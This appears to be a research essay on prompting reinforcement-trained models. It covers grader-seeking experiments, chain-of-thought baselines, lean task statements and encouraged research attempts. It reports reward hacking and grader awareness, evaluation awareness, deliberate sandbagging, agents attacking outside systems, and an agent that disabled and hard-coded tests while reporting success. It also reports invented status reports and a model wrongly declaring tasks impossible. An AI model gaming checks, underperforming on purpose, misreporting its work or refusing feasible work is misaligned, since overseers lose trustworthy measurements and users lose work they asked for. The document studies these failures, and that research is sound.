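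An argument from March 2026 explains the behaviour using demand characteristics, a term from psychology for cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and act accordingly. The experimenter then ends up measuring their guess. The text used in base training includes discussion of RLHF, reward models and safety tests. A model that infers what a grader is looking for will tend to score higher wherever the grading is imperfect, so reinforcement learning will strengthen that kind of reasoning. This can happen even if the model has no hidden goal and no prior wish for reward.

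The evidence comes from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities. Between an early and a late checkpoint (saved versions of the model), the share of attempts in which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This fits the argument, but it also fits the rival explanation that the model has goals of its own and watches for tests to protect them. The two explanations predict different behavior. If the model is only responding to cues, it should write less about being evaluated when there are no signs of a test, or when it is credibly assured that nobody is testing it. All the attempts came from test-like settings, so they can't show which explanation is right.

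### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developer intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To tell the two models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created a conflict between the grader's rewards and the developer's intentions in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards can create such a conflict, but some models recognised that as a test and gave the answer they thought the tester wanted. The researchers instead used synthetic documents to change the model's beliefs.

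They trained one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy got the same story with the preferences reversed. Two copies are necessary because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. If R₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly rewards it and the other party opposes it, and R₂ is the rate when these preferences are reversed, the measure is

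gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from the o3 run, none of which had safety training. Averaged across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

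Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needed that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything about the grader, so nearly all the change came from the documents that said the grader valued honesty. Its good behaviour in that condition depended on what it believed about the grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

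This is good evidence that some training makes a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and a model that shows no gap might have failed to recall the documents. The researchers say that a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

Højmark and colleagues collect related signs in released models from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered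 its reward. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model deliberately submitted a worse answer to avoid suspicion, so its score understated its ability.

### Pleasing the grader or repeating a habit?

In August 2026, after developers disclosed that agents had attacked outside systems during training and testing, researchers and commentators argued online about how far such findings extend to everyday use. One side distinguished fixed habits, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from the pursuit of reward, where the model changes its behaviour when it learns that the grader rewards something else.

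The case for habits rests on what users see. Chat models have verbal mannerisms that a reward model probably once scored highly. When a user explains why a mannerism is annoying, the model will agree and even give the reasons, then keep using it. A model that was trying to please this user, or a judge who could see the user's reaction, would stop. Models also seem to behave differently in everyday work than in tests. METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness, yet some people who program with that model every day report almost none. On this view, training has produced a model that pursues a grade when a task looks graded and otherwise mostly behaves as an assistant, with some leftover mannerisms.

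Critics replied that other heavy users do see models gaming tests in ordinary programming. They also pointed to the belief experiments, since a fixed habit wouldn't change when documents changed what the model believed about its grader. And good behaviour on work with no obvious score, such as software design, may not show that the model has stopped pursuing reward, because developers probably train on such work too, with other models as graders. A third suggestion was that the behaviour depends on supervision. One user left a model working alone for hours on a few hundred tests. It reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and hard-coded the results of 10 others. The same user saw few problems in short sessions with frequent instructions.

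The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. The defender of the habit view accepted the belief experiments, and Højmark and colleagues accept that reward-seeking depends on context. The experiments rule out fixed habits as a full explanation of how the late o3 checkpoint behaved in coding tests. They provide little evidence about how a released model behaves in ordinary conversation, where both sides still rely mostly on personal experience.

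They also disagreed about when thinking about the grader is a fault. Many exam questions are ambiguous, and people usually resolve the ambiguity by asking what the question's writer meant. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint was asked whether a passage was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It tried at length to work out who had written the question and why, which is roughly what a careful human reader would have to do. The researchers who published the transcript agreed that such reasoning is harmless in itself. It becomes a problem for measurement when the model's guess about how its answer will be marked replaces its own view of the answer.

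One participant described an informal comparison. When a model received a numerical score after each attempt, it raised the score in ways that missed the point of the task. When it received the same criteria as a description of what the user wanted, its solutions were more sensible, though they perhaps scored slightly lower. In a controlled version, experimenters could ask models to repair the median function, giving one group a mark scheme and another the same criteria as a colleague's request. They could then compare the repairs and how honestly the models reported what they had done. If only the honesty differed, an examiner could use mark schemes to measure ability but would need tasks without them to measure honesty.

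## Why did worked examples and "think step by step" lose their value?

Two papers from 2022 found that language models did much better when the prompt got them to write out their reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. A solved example for the faulty median function might show only that it returns 3 for the list [4, 1, 3, 2]. A worked example adds the steps: the sorted list is [1, 2, 3, 4], half its length is 2, and position 2, counting from 0, holds 3. A model that continues this pattern writes similar steps for the next list and can use each step when it predicts the following one.

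In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples before school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The score of PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 18% to 57%. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the question without any examples, which raised an InstructGPT model's score on the same test from 10% to 41%.

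The gain from such a prompt depends on what the model would have done without it. Let r be the probability that a model reasons in writing under the plain prompt, C its accuracy when it reasons, and F its accuracy when it answers at once. Its accuracy under the plain prompt is rC + (1 − r)F. If the instruction makes it reason every time, its accuracy becomes C, so

gain = C − [rC + (1 − r)F] = (1 − r)(C − F)

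Suppose two models both answer 90% of questions correctly when they reason first and 40% when they don't. Telling them to think step by step adds 50 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that never reasons unprompted, but only 5 to that of a model that already reasons nine times out of ten.

### Models that reason without being asked

Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises r. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during this training, and its replies grew much longer. The rewards didn't specify how to reason or for how long. Attempts in which the model checked its steps presumably succeeded more often, so training made such checking more likely.

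DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human solutions to imitate. Its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, partly because written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts. If they were right, a human's worked example in a prompt might also be a poor guide for a reasoning model.

Chat models can learn the same behavior without this kind of training. DeepSeek notes that the training data for its V3 base model contained a lot of mathematics and code, and concludes that it therefore already included a good deal of written-out reasoning. A chat model built on such a base may reason through many questions even when not told to.

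### Worked examples given to reasoning models

DeepSeek reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. The paper gives no figures for this.

In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) studied the same question using medical exams. Some of them had earlier developed Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method for GPT-4. For each exam question, Medprompt searched a database for similar questions and put them in the prompt with explanations that GPT-4 had written. It also asked for step-by-step reasoning, ran the question several times with the answer options in a different order each time, and chose the most common answer. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the original GPT-4 scored 78.9% with a plain prompt and GPT-4 Turbo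 scored 90.2% with Medprompt. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 96.0% with a plain prompt. It also led by 98.2% to 92.7% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, so memorised questions are unlikely to explain its lead.

The researchers then tested the parts of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples significantly lowered its MedQA score, and on the other exams examples either had little effect or lowered the score. A fuller description of the task helped slightly. Majority voting helped on every exam, and accuracy tended to rise when the researchers prompted the model to reason for longer. The parts that still worked gave o1-preview more attempts or more reasoning, and its training had not made these redundant.

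*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether old examples are too crude for new models by using long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave five open reasoning models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the solved problems most similar to each test question, chosen from a collection of 114,000. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on graduate-level science questions were smaller, at 4% to 8% with three examples. Two of the models had learned to reason from R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't be the cause.

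The paper attributes the loss to models copying the example and failing to adapt its method to the new problem. In one case, the example problem didn't allow any two people to sit next to each other, while the test question asked for seatings in which nobody sits between two other people. The model applied the example's stricter rule to the test question. If copying causes part of the loss, removing the example before the final answer should help. The researchers let two models reason with an example in the prompt, deleted it, and then had them answer from their reasoning alone. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the models still did better when they never saw an example, so the example had probably already made the reasoning worse.

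The examples did contain useful information. When the researchers had a model compare the example with the new problem, write down which ideas carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example, it usually did better than with no example. GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 rose from 34% to 48%. The gain for o1-mini was only 2.7 points, less than one question on a 30-question test.

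*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It found that one worked example gave most of the R1-distilled models their best or nearly best score on AIME 2024, though further examples rarely helped and often hurt. But it reports a 467% improvement over direct answers for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is possible only if the direct score was below 18%, very low for a model trained on R1's output. The direct prompt may have kept the model from reasoning, in which case the example helped mostly by letting it reason.

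### Examples and instructions given to chat models

The evidence on chat models is more mixed. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on writing Python functions. The table shows how many of the 195 functions passed their tests, averaged over three runs. The last column is for prompts with two correct worked examples and two scrambled ones labelled as wrong.

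| Model | Plain request | Two examples | "Step by step" | Right and wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | 90.0 | 80.7 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.0 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 77.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.7 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | 88.7 | 76.3 | 89.0 |

Two examples helped GPT-3.5 with about eight more functions but GPT-4o with only about two. The paper concludes that newer GPT models gain less from elaborate prompts, or even do worse with them, while Qwen models still benefit substantially from examples. The figures only partly support this. GPT-4o still gained nearly eight functions from the mixture of right and wrong examples. Qwen2 did worse with examples, and Qwen2.5's gain of fewer than two functions could easily be chance. Telling the models to reason step by step helped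 only Mistral-7B, which started with the lowest score.

A model's age may matter more than its size. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) corrected the format of every answer before scoring, so examples could help only by improving the reasoning. They helped two older 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, but the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-3B did best without them, although both are less than half the size. Very small models may still need examples, since the newer LLaMA3.2-1B also did better with them.

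Examples can also help a strong recent model a little. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that eight examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 71.0% to 79.7% and Qwen3.5-27B from 96.5% to 98.0% on the easy part of a logic test. With all eight examples altered, the models still scored 80.1% and 97.6%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the altered details. OpenAI's general prompting guide still recommends examples for steering a model towards a new task, such as labelling product reviews with a single word. Here the examples show the model what output the user wants, which it can't work out by reasoning.

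In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight kinds of prompt on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Eight chat models averaged 48.3% when the prompt asked for the answer letter only. Five prompts that asked for reasoning raised this by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference between them. "Think step by step" did as well as a request for a plan, and adding the role of a reliability engineer made no difference. Four open models with their reasoning mode on averaged 70.8% with the plain prompt, and none of the five reasoning prompts changed that by more than 0.51 points.

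Switching on reasoning mode still raised scores, by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 (from 61.2% to 73.9%) but only 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. Preet and colleagues checked that neither model produced hidden reasoning tokens with the mode off, but both could still write up to 4,096 tokens in the visible reply. If Claude did more of its working there, the 2.1 points would understate how much reasoning helps it. GPT-5 was excluded from this comparison because it produced hidden reasoning on 18.2% of questions even when the researchers requested none.

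### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

Most measurements of chain-of-thought prompting compare it with a direct answer, but don't prevent the model from reasoning before it gives that answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 published comparisons and found this weakness in 16 of them.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave 29 open chat models of up to 35 billion parameters the same questions in three ways, with any reasoning mode switched off. The chain-of-thought prompt added "Let's think step by step." The requested baseline asked for only the final answer. The forced baseline made the same request, but the researchers also wrote the opening of the answer box in the model's reply and let the model write at most 16 more tokens. They repeated everything with 24 prompt templates. The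 questions came from GSM8K, the 398 problems in MATH-500 with numeric answers, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks.

Many models still gave long answers when asked not to show their working. On average, 43% of answers to this request ran past 16 tokens on each mathematics test, as did 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Even with a stricter instruction not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of GSM8K answers were long. When the prompt didn't mention working at all, every answer was long.

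Some long answers contain no reasoning, since some models just repeat the question. A language model read 2,525 of the answers and found a real step of reasoning in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Multiplying these percentages by the share of answers that were long on each benchmark suggests that the models reasoned on a little over a quarter of the mathematics questions and about one in seven of the BIG-Bench Hard questions.

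That reasoning made the direct answers more accurate. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored only 17.7% when they were forced to answer at once, and 46.9% when the prompt told them to think step by step. The models also gave long answers more often on harder questions, where reasoning helps most.

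Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, was the most accurate model tested. The researchers ran it separately with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. It had given long answers to 79% of the requests, and all 80 of the long answers sampled contained reasoning.

The choice of baseline also changed which models appeared to benefit most. When the researchers compared models in pairs, changing the baseline reversed which one gained more in about one pair in five on both mathematics tests, and slightly less often on BIG-Bench Hard. Random variation in the prompts explains little of this, because 92% to 96% of pairs kept the same order when only the template changed. Reversals also occurred among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters.

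The way answers were collected could even change the direction of an effect. The researchers put five solved GSM8K problems in the prompt, showing only the answers. With requested answers, where models were free to reason, the examples lowered accuracy by an average of 5.67 points. The models imitated the short answers and reasoned less often, and the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. With forced answers, where models couldn't reason anyway, the examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.87 points.

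A study that used only requested answers could have concluded that examples confuse modern chat models. This explanation doesn't account for the losses in *From Harm to Help*, where the examples contained long reasoning. Examples also taught the models how to format an answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, they raised the accuracy of requested answers by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.4 points when the scorer also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

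### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

Ariel and colleagues offer a simple correction. Let w be the share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers, w takes the place of r in the formula for the gain:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Counting w requires only the reply lengths, not an answer key. The table shows the same calculation for Qwen4-Max on 100 questions from each of the three tests, with gains in points.

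| Test | w | Gain over forced answers | Predicted gain over requested answers | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Across the 29 open models, the correction reduced the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 84 to 24 out of 406 on MATH-500, and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. This could matter to a company that can afford the extra tokens for only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If it chose by the gain over forced answers but then used requested answers, it would fall short of the best possible choice on MATH-500 by 13.2 points per chosen model. The correction would reduce that shortfall to 0.8 points.

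On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the scorer accepted answers in the wrong format. It failed on HotpotQA, a test that the researchers had held back until the end, where the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from 84 to 88. HotpotQA's questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many of the answers are long names. A reply could therefore run past 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long replies contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also added little on HotpotQA, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small errors were enough to change the order.

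Forced answers aren't a pure measure of ability without reasoning either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B almost never gave long answers, yet it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers started the answer box for it and 36.2% when they didn't. Starting the box changed something other than the amount of reasoning, perhaps by acting as a cue. A company that will ask its models for short answers should test them with that request, whether or not the models comply.

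### How much of the decline is real

In a 2025 Wharton School report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting, Lennart Meincke and colleagues concluded that the technique helps models that don't reason unprompted, especially older and smaller ones, but does almost nothing for dedicated reasoning models. Ariel and colleagues point out that this conclusion rests on requested baselines. In their own tests on MATH-500, the gain from reasoning rose by about 1.07 points for each extra point of forced accuracy, but by only 0.03 points when they used requested answers. Among these models, stronger ones gained more from reasoning, but the usual baseline hid most of that difference.

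Part of the decline among the strongest models is real, though. The median open model gained 43.6 points over its forced answers on MATH-500, while Qwen4-Max gained 16.0. Reasoning in the baseline can't explain this difference, because a forced answer leaves almost no room for it. Qwen4-Max gets about 84% of the problems right without writing out any reasoning, compared with 22% for the median open model, so it has much less left to gain. The further drop from 16.0 points to 2.7 comes mostly from reasoning that Qwen4-Max did even when asked not to.

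A change in baselines may also exaggerate how much the benefit of these techniques has fallen since 2022. Wei and colleagues compared worked examples with examples that gave only the answers, a kind of prompt that nearly stopped spontaneous reasoning in tests by Ariel and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues ended their baseline prompt with a cue such as "The answer is", which also makes an immediate answer likely. In many later studies, the baseline prompt only asked for the answer, and by then models had learned to reason without being told to. Repeating the old comparison exactly would be difficult because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers.

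If a model already reasons, adding "think step by step" to the prompt does almost nothing, and a worked example can make the answer worse. But an evaluator who prevents the model from reasoning may badly underestimate its ability, by nearly 13 points in GPT-5.4's case.

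## How should a task be put to an agent trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning rewards an agent like GLM-5 for its results, so the agent tends to learn whatever methods pass the checks used in training. A prompt that prescribes a method may replace a good one the agent has learned with a worse one.

Let π(m) be the probability that an agent chooses method m when the prompt leaves the choice open, and q(m) the success rate of that method. The agent's overall success rate is

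success = Σ π(m) q(m)

A prompt that imposes a single method m₀ changes the agent's success rate to q(m₀), so it helps only if m₀ succeeds more often than the agent does when it chooses its own method. Suppose a careful method succeeds 80% of the time, a hasty one 20%, and the procedure in the user's prompt 60%. An agent that picks the careful method 30% of the time and the hasty one otherwise succeeds on 38% of tasks, so the procedure raises its success rate by 22 percentage points. If training teaches the agent to pick the careful method 95% of the time, it succeeds on 77% of tasks, and the same procedure lowers its success rate by 17 points.

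These figures are invented, but they fit the advice Anthropic and OpenAI now give. Both tell users to describe the result they want, how to recognise it, what the agent may not do and when it should stop, and to leave most of the method to the model. They attribute the change to more capable models with better judgement, and don't single out reinforcement learning.

### What the developers removed

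Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company cut more than four fifths of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, for newer models including Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable drop in scores on its coding tests. The old prompt told the agent to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some complicated code and for users who wanted documentation, but Anthropic accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt asks for "code that reads like the surrounding code", with the same density of comments.

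Contradictions were another reason for the cut. Anthropic found single requests in transcripts of its own staff's sessions that contained instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. One instruction might come from the system prompt and the other from the user or from a skill (a file of instructions that an agent loads when needed). The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to reason about the conflict first. Anthropic also found that examples of how to use a tool kept newer models from exploring other uses, so it now prefers to put the guidance into the tool's design. For example, a to-do list that accepts only "pending", "in progress" and "completed" as statuses needs little explanation.

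Anthropic's result shows that the agent didn't need most of the old prompt on its coding evaluations. But Anthropic reports no gain from removing it, so we can't conclude that the old prompt did any harm. Some of the instructions also moved into skills for code review and verification, which the agent can now load. And Anthropic originally wrote some of its strictest guidance to prevent rare disasters, such as deleted files, that could easily go unnoticed in an average score on coding tasks.

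OpenAI makes a stronger claim for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15%, while cutting tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs or the prompts it compared, and calls the ranges "directional". It advises starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. It recommends keeping an example if it expresses a product requirement or corrects a fault found in testing. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) dates this guidance to 9 July 2026, so the two companies published similar advice about two weeks apart.

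In its earlier guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI explained that old prompts "over-specify the process" because older models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, the extra steps can narrow the search for a solution or make the answers mechanical. For a customer service agent, OpenAI recommends a prompt that asks the agent to resolve the customer's issue and defines success as a decision based on the policy and the account data, with any permitted action completed before the reply. If evidence is missing, the agent should ask for the smallest missing item. OpenAI advises against telling the agent to inspect one record, then another, then compare every field, unless each step is necessary.

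The same guide reserves words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules with no exceptions. For matters of judgement, it recommends a decision rule, such as searching again only if a required fact is still missing. This distinction matters more for a model that follows instructions closely. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts in a "literal and thorough manner", so the model may always follow an outdated rule that an earlier model followed only half the time.

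### Outside tests of longer instructions

The best independent evidence concerns context files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which developers add to a code repository to brief any agent that works there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less known ones. The popular repositories had no context files, so the agents generated them. The less known ones had files committed by their developers, and the researchers ran each agent with the developers' file, with a generated file and with none.

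Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by about 0.5% in the popular repositories and 2% in the others. Developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files had a much clearer effect on cost, which they raised by 20% to 23%. With GPT-5.2, for example, the average cost of a task in the popular repositories rose from $0.32 to $0.43.

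The agents followed the instructions in the files closely, which led them to explore more, test more and reason for longer, but mostly didn't help them solve more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only requirements that an agent couldn't learn from the existing documentation, such as an unusual convention.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested general style guides and notes in three Python repositories and also found no gain in correctness, but the test was too small to rule out effects below about 10 to 15 percentage points. A selective version of the files did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite, so a context file may save money even when it doesn't change the result.

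Both papers support the claim that unnecessary text costs money. They tested adding information about a repository, not removing a prescribed procedure, so they don't confirm OpenAI's claim that a leaner prompt raises scores.

A prompt written for one model can also make another perform worse. Gwern Branwen's *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* describes a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't make even the simplest copyediting suggestions on his blog posts. Gwern found that the user had pasted in an old system prompt for ChatGPT, which made Claude say almost nothing.

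That prompt was both old and written for another company's model, so we can't tell from this case which difference mattered. Age alone could be enough, judging by OpenAI's advice on moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 writes shorter replies by default, so an instruction such as "Be concise" carried over from a GPT-5.5 prompt can make them too short.

### Why shorter is not always better

OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 brings back some instructions that a strict reading of the earlier advice would remove. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption, so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. To prevent this, OpenAI suggests a passage telling the model to persist until the goal is complete, unless a step would be destructive or irreversible. OpenAI also suggests a passage on how much testing to do for small coding jobs,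 where the model tends to test too much.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than earlier models and can be more sensitive to instructions in skills and context files. Unclear or contradictory instructions there may make it pause early, so OpenAI strongly recommends checking these files. If the model stops unexpectedly, the user can ask it to name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop.

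The right length for a prompt depends on what the model does without instructions. An instruction helps when it supplies something the model can't know or corrects a habit that tests have revealed, but a correction may be outdated a year later. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of the output. But the same guide contains more than a dozen passages to paste into prompts, most of which correct particular habits. Anthropic's general prompting reference now opens with guidance on individual models, followed by general techniques.

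### Rewriting an old prompt

For the faulty median function, an old-style prompt might look like this. Both this prompt and its replacement are invented.

```
You are a world-class Python engineer. Think step by step.

1. Read every file in the repository.
2. Write a plan with at least five steps.
3. Open stats.py and find the line that returns the median.
4. Change only that line.
5. Run the full test suite after every edit.

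NEVER add comments. ALWAYS explain every decision.
Keep going until everything works.
```

The same job as a task statement:

```
test_median is failing. Fix the library so it returns the correct
median of any non-empty list of numbers. Our billing reports use
these figures, so a fix that only passes the test won't help.
```

Done when:
- every function in the library that calculates a median is correct
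- the full test suite passes

Limits: edit only files under src/. Do not change, skip or
special-case any test. Do not install packages.

Stop when both conditions hold, and report what you changed and
which tests you ran. If no honest change can satisfy the test, stop
and show why.
```

The second prompt is longer because it replaces the procedure with information about the job. If another function in the library contained a copy of the faulty line, an agent following step 4 of the first prompt would leave the copy alone, but the first condition of the second prompt covers it. Step 5 would also make the agent run every test after each small edit, though one relevant test would often be enough.

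The sentence about billing gives the purpose of the work. Anthropic advises telling Fable 5 the purpose because the model can then connect the task to relevant information without guessing at the user's intent. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) adds that an agent has to guess whenever it meets something the prompt left open, and that longer jobs contain more such gaps. Without the sentence about billing, the agent might assume that only passing the test mattered.

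The limits define what the agent is permitted to do. Under OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guidance, an agent asked to explain or review something may inspect and report, and one asked to fix something may make local changes and run tests. Purchases, destructive actions and changes to outside systems need confirmation. OpenAI also recommends stating such a policy only once, because repeating "ask first" can make the agent seek approval for ordinary steps.

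Asking the agent for a report gives the user something to check. For long runs, Anthropic also suggests telling Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against a tool result before reporting it. In Anthropic's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them.

For a capability test, the task statement must not give away the answer. This one leaves out that the fault affects lists with an even number of entries, so the agent still has to find this out. It also leaves out whether a solution exists, and including that can change the result considerably.

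### Attempts that began with a refusal

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Its 128-bit version scrambles the data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the strength of the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on a seven-round version.

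At first Claude would not engage with the problem, and wrote that improving on existing attacks was impossible. In one early run it concluded that "AES-128 r5/r6 is just genuinely hard", meaning the versions with five and six rounds. In another it reported that it had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In response, Claude rewrote its own harness to include an instruction to look for new ideas, which led to some progress on six rounds.

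The researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent three more substantive messages over the next three days. In the first, the researcher rejected simple attacks and asked for new ones. In the second, they refused to change the cipher and asked for something worth publishing, and in the third they asked for "proper research". Claude eventually found a way to spare the attacker one guess among 256 possible values. The new method needs more computation at each step, but the attack is still 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how the speed is measured. It is not a practical threat, because it still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs chosen by the attacker.

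A similar thing happened in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine how primes are distributed lie on one line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published that August, reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

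An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee asked it to try again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each work on part of a job. The employee mostly contributed variations of "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Two subagents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried and failed to find others, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The proof combined existing results in a new way, and Claude also produced a version that a computer could check.

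Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress. It suggests the doubt may have come from training, where Claude learned how difficult open problems are and how limited AI models are. This is plausible, since a model's training text was written before the model existed and can only describe weaker ones. That text also describes AES as one of the most thoroughly studied ciphers in the world, so a model that predicts text well would probably continue a request to break it with an explanation of why nobody can.

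### What else changed between the attempts

The amount of computation changed along with the encouragement. The AES attack took about a billion output tokens and roughly $100,000 of computing at Anthropic's prices. The zeta-function work took 31 million output tokens, and its second attempt went much deeper than the first. One commenter in the discussion *What use is prompting if there's ASI* (artificial superintelligence) took the plain messages in the AES case as a sign that a person's skill matters less than "the size of their wallet".

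A new attempt can also succeed by chance. In the same cryptography project, Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible. A second agent, which was investigating the same idea, found a way to make it work and exchanged messages with the first until they agreed. Both agents were the same model, so a second attempt might have reversed the first verdict even without encouragement.

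Besides encouragement, the messages also contained a success criterion ("worth publishing") and a limit on the task (the refusal to change the cipher), so they may have worked for the same reason that a good task statement does. Anthropic described these attempts because they succeeded, and neither post counts the encouraged attempts that failed. The two cases therefore can't show how much the encouragement contributed, but they do show that a model's early statement that a task is impossible is poor evidence about its ability.

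### A controlled test

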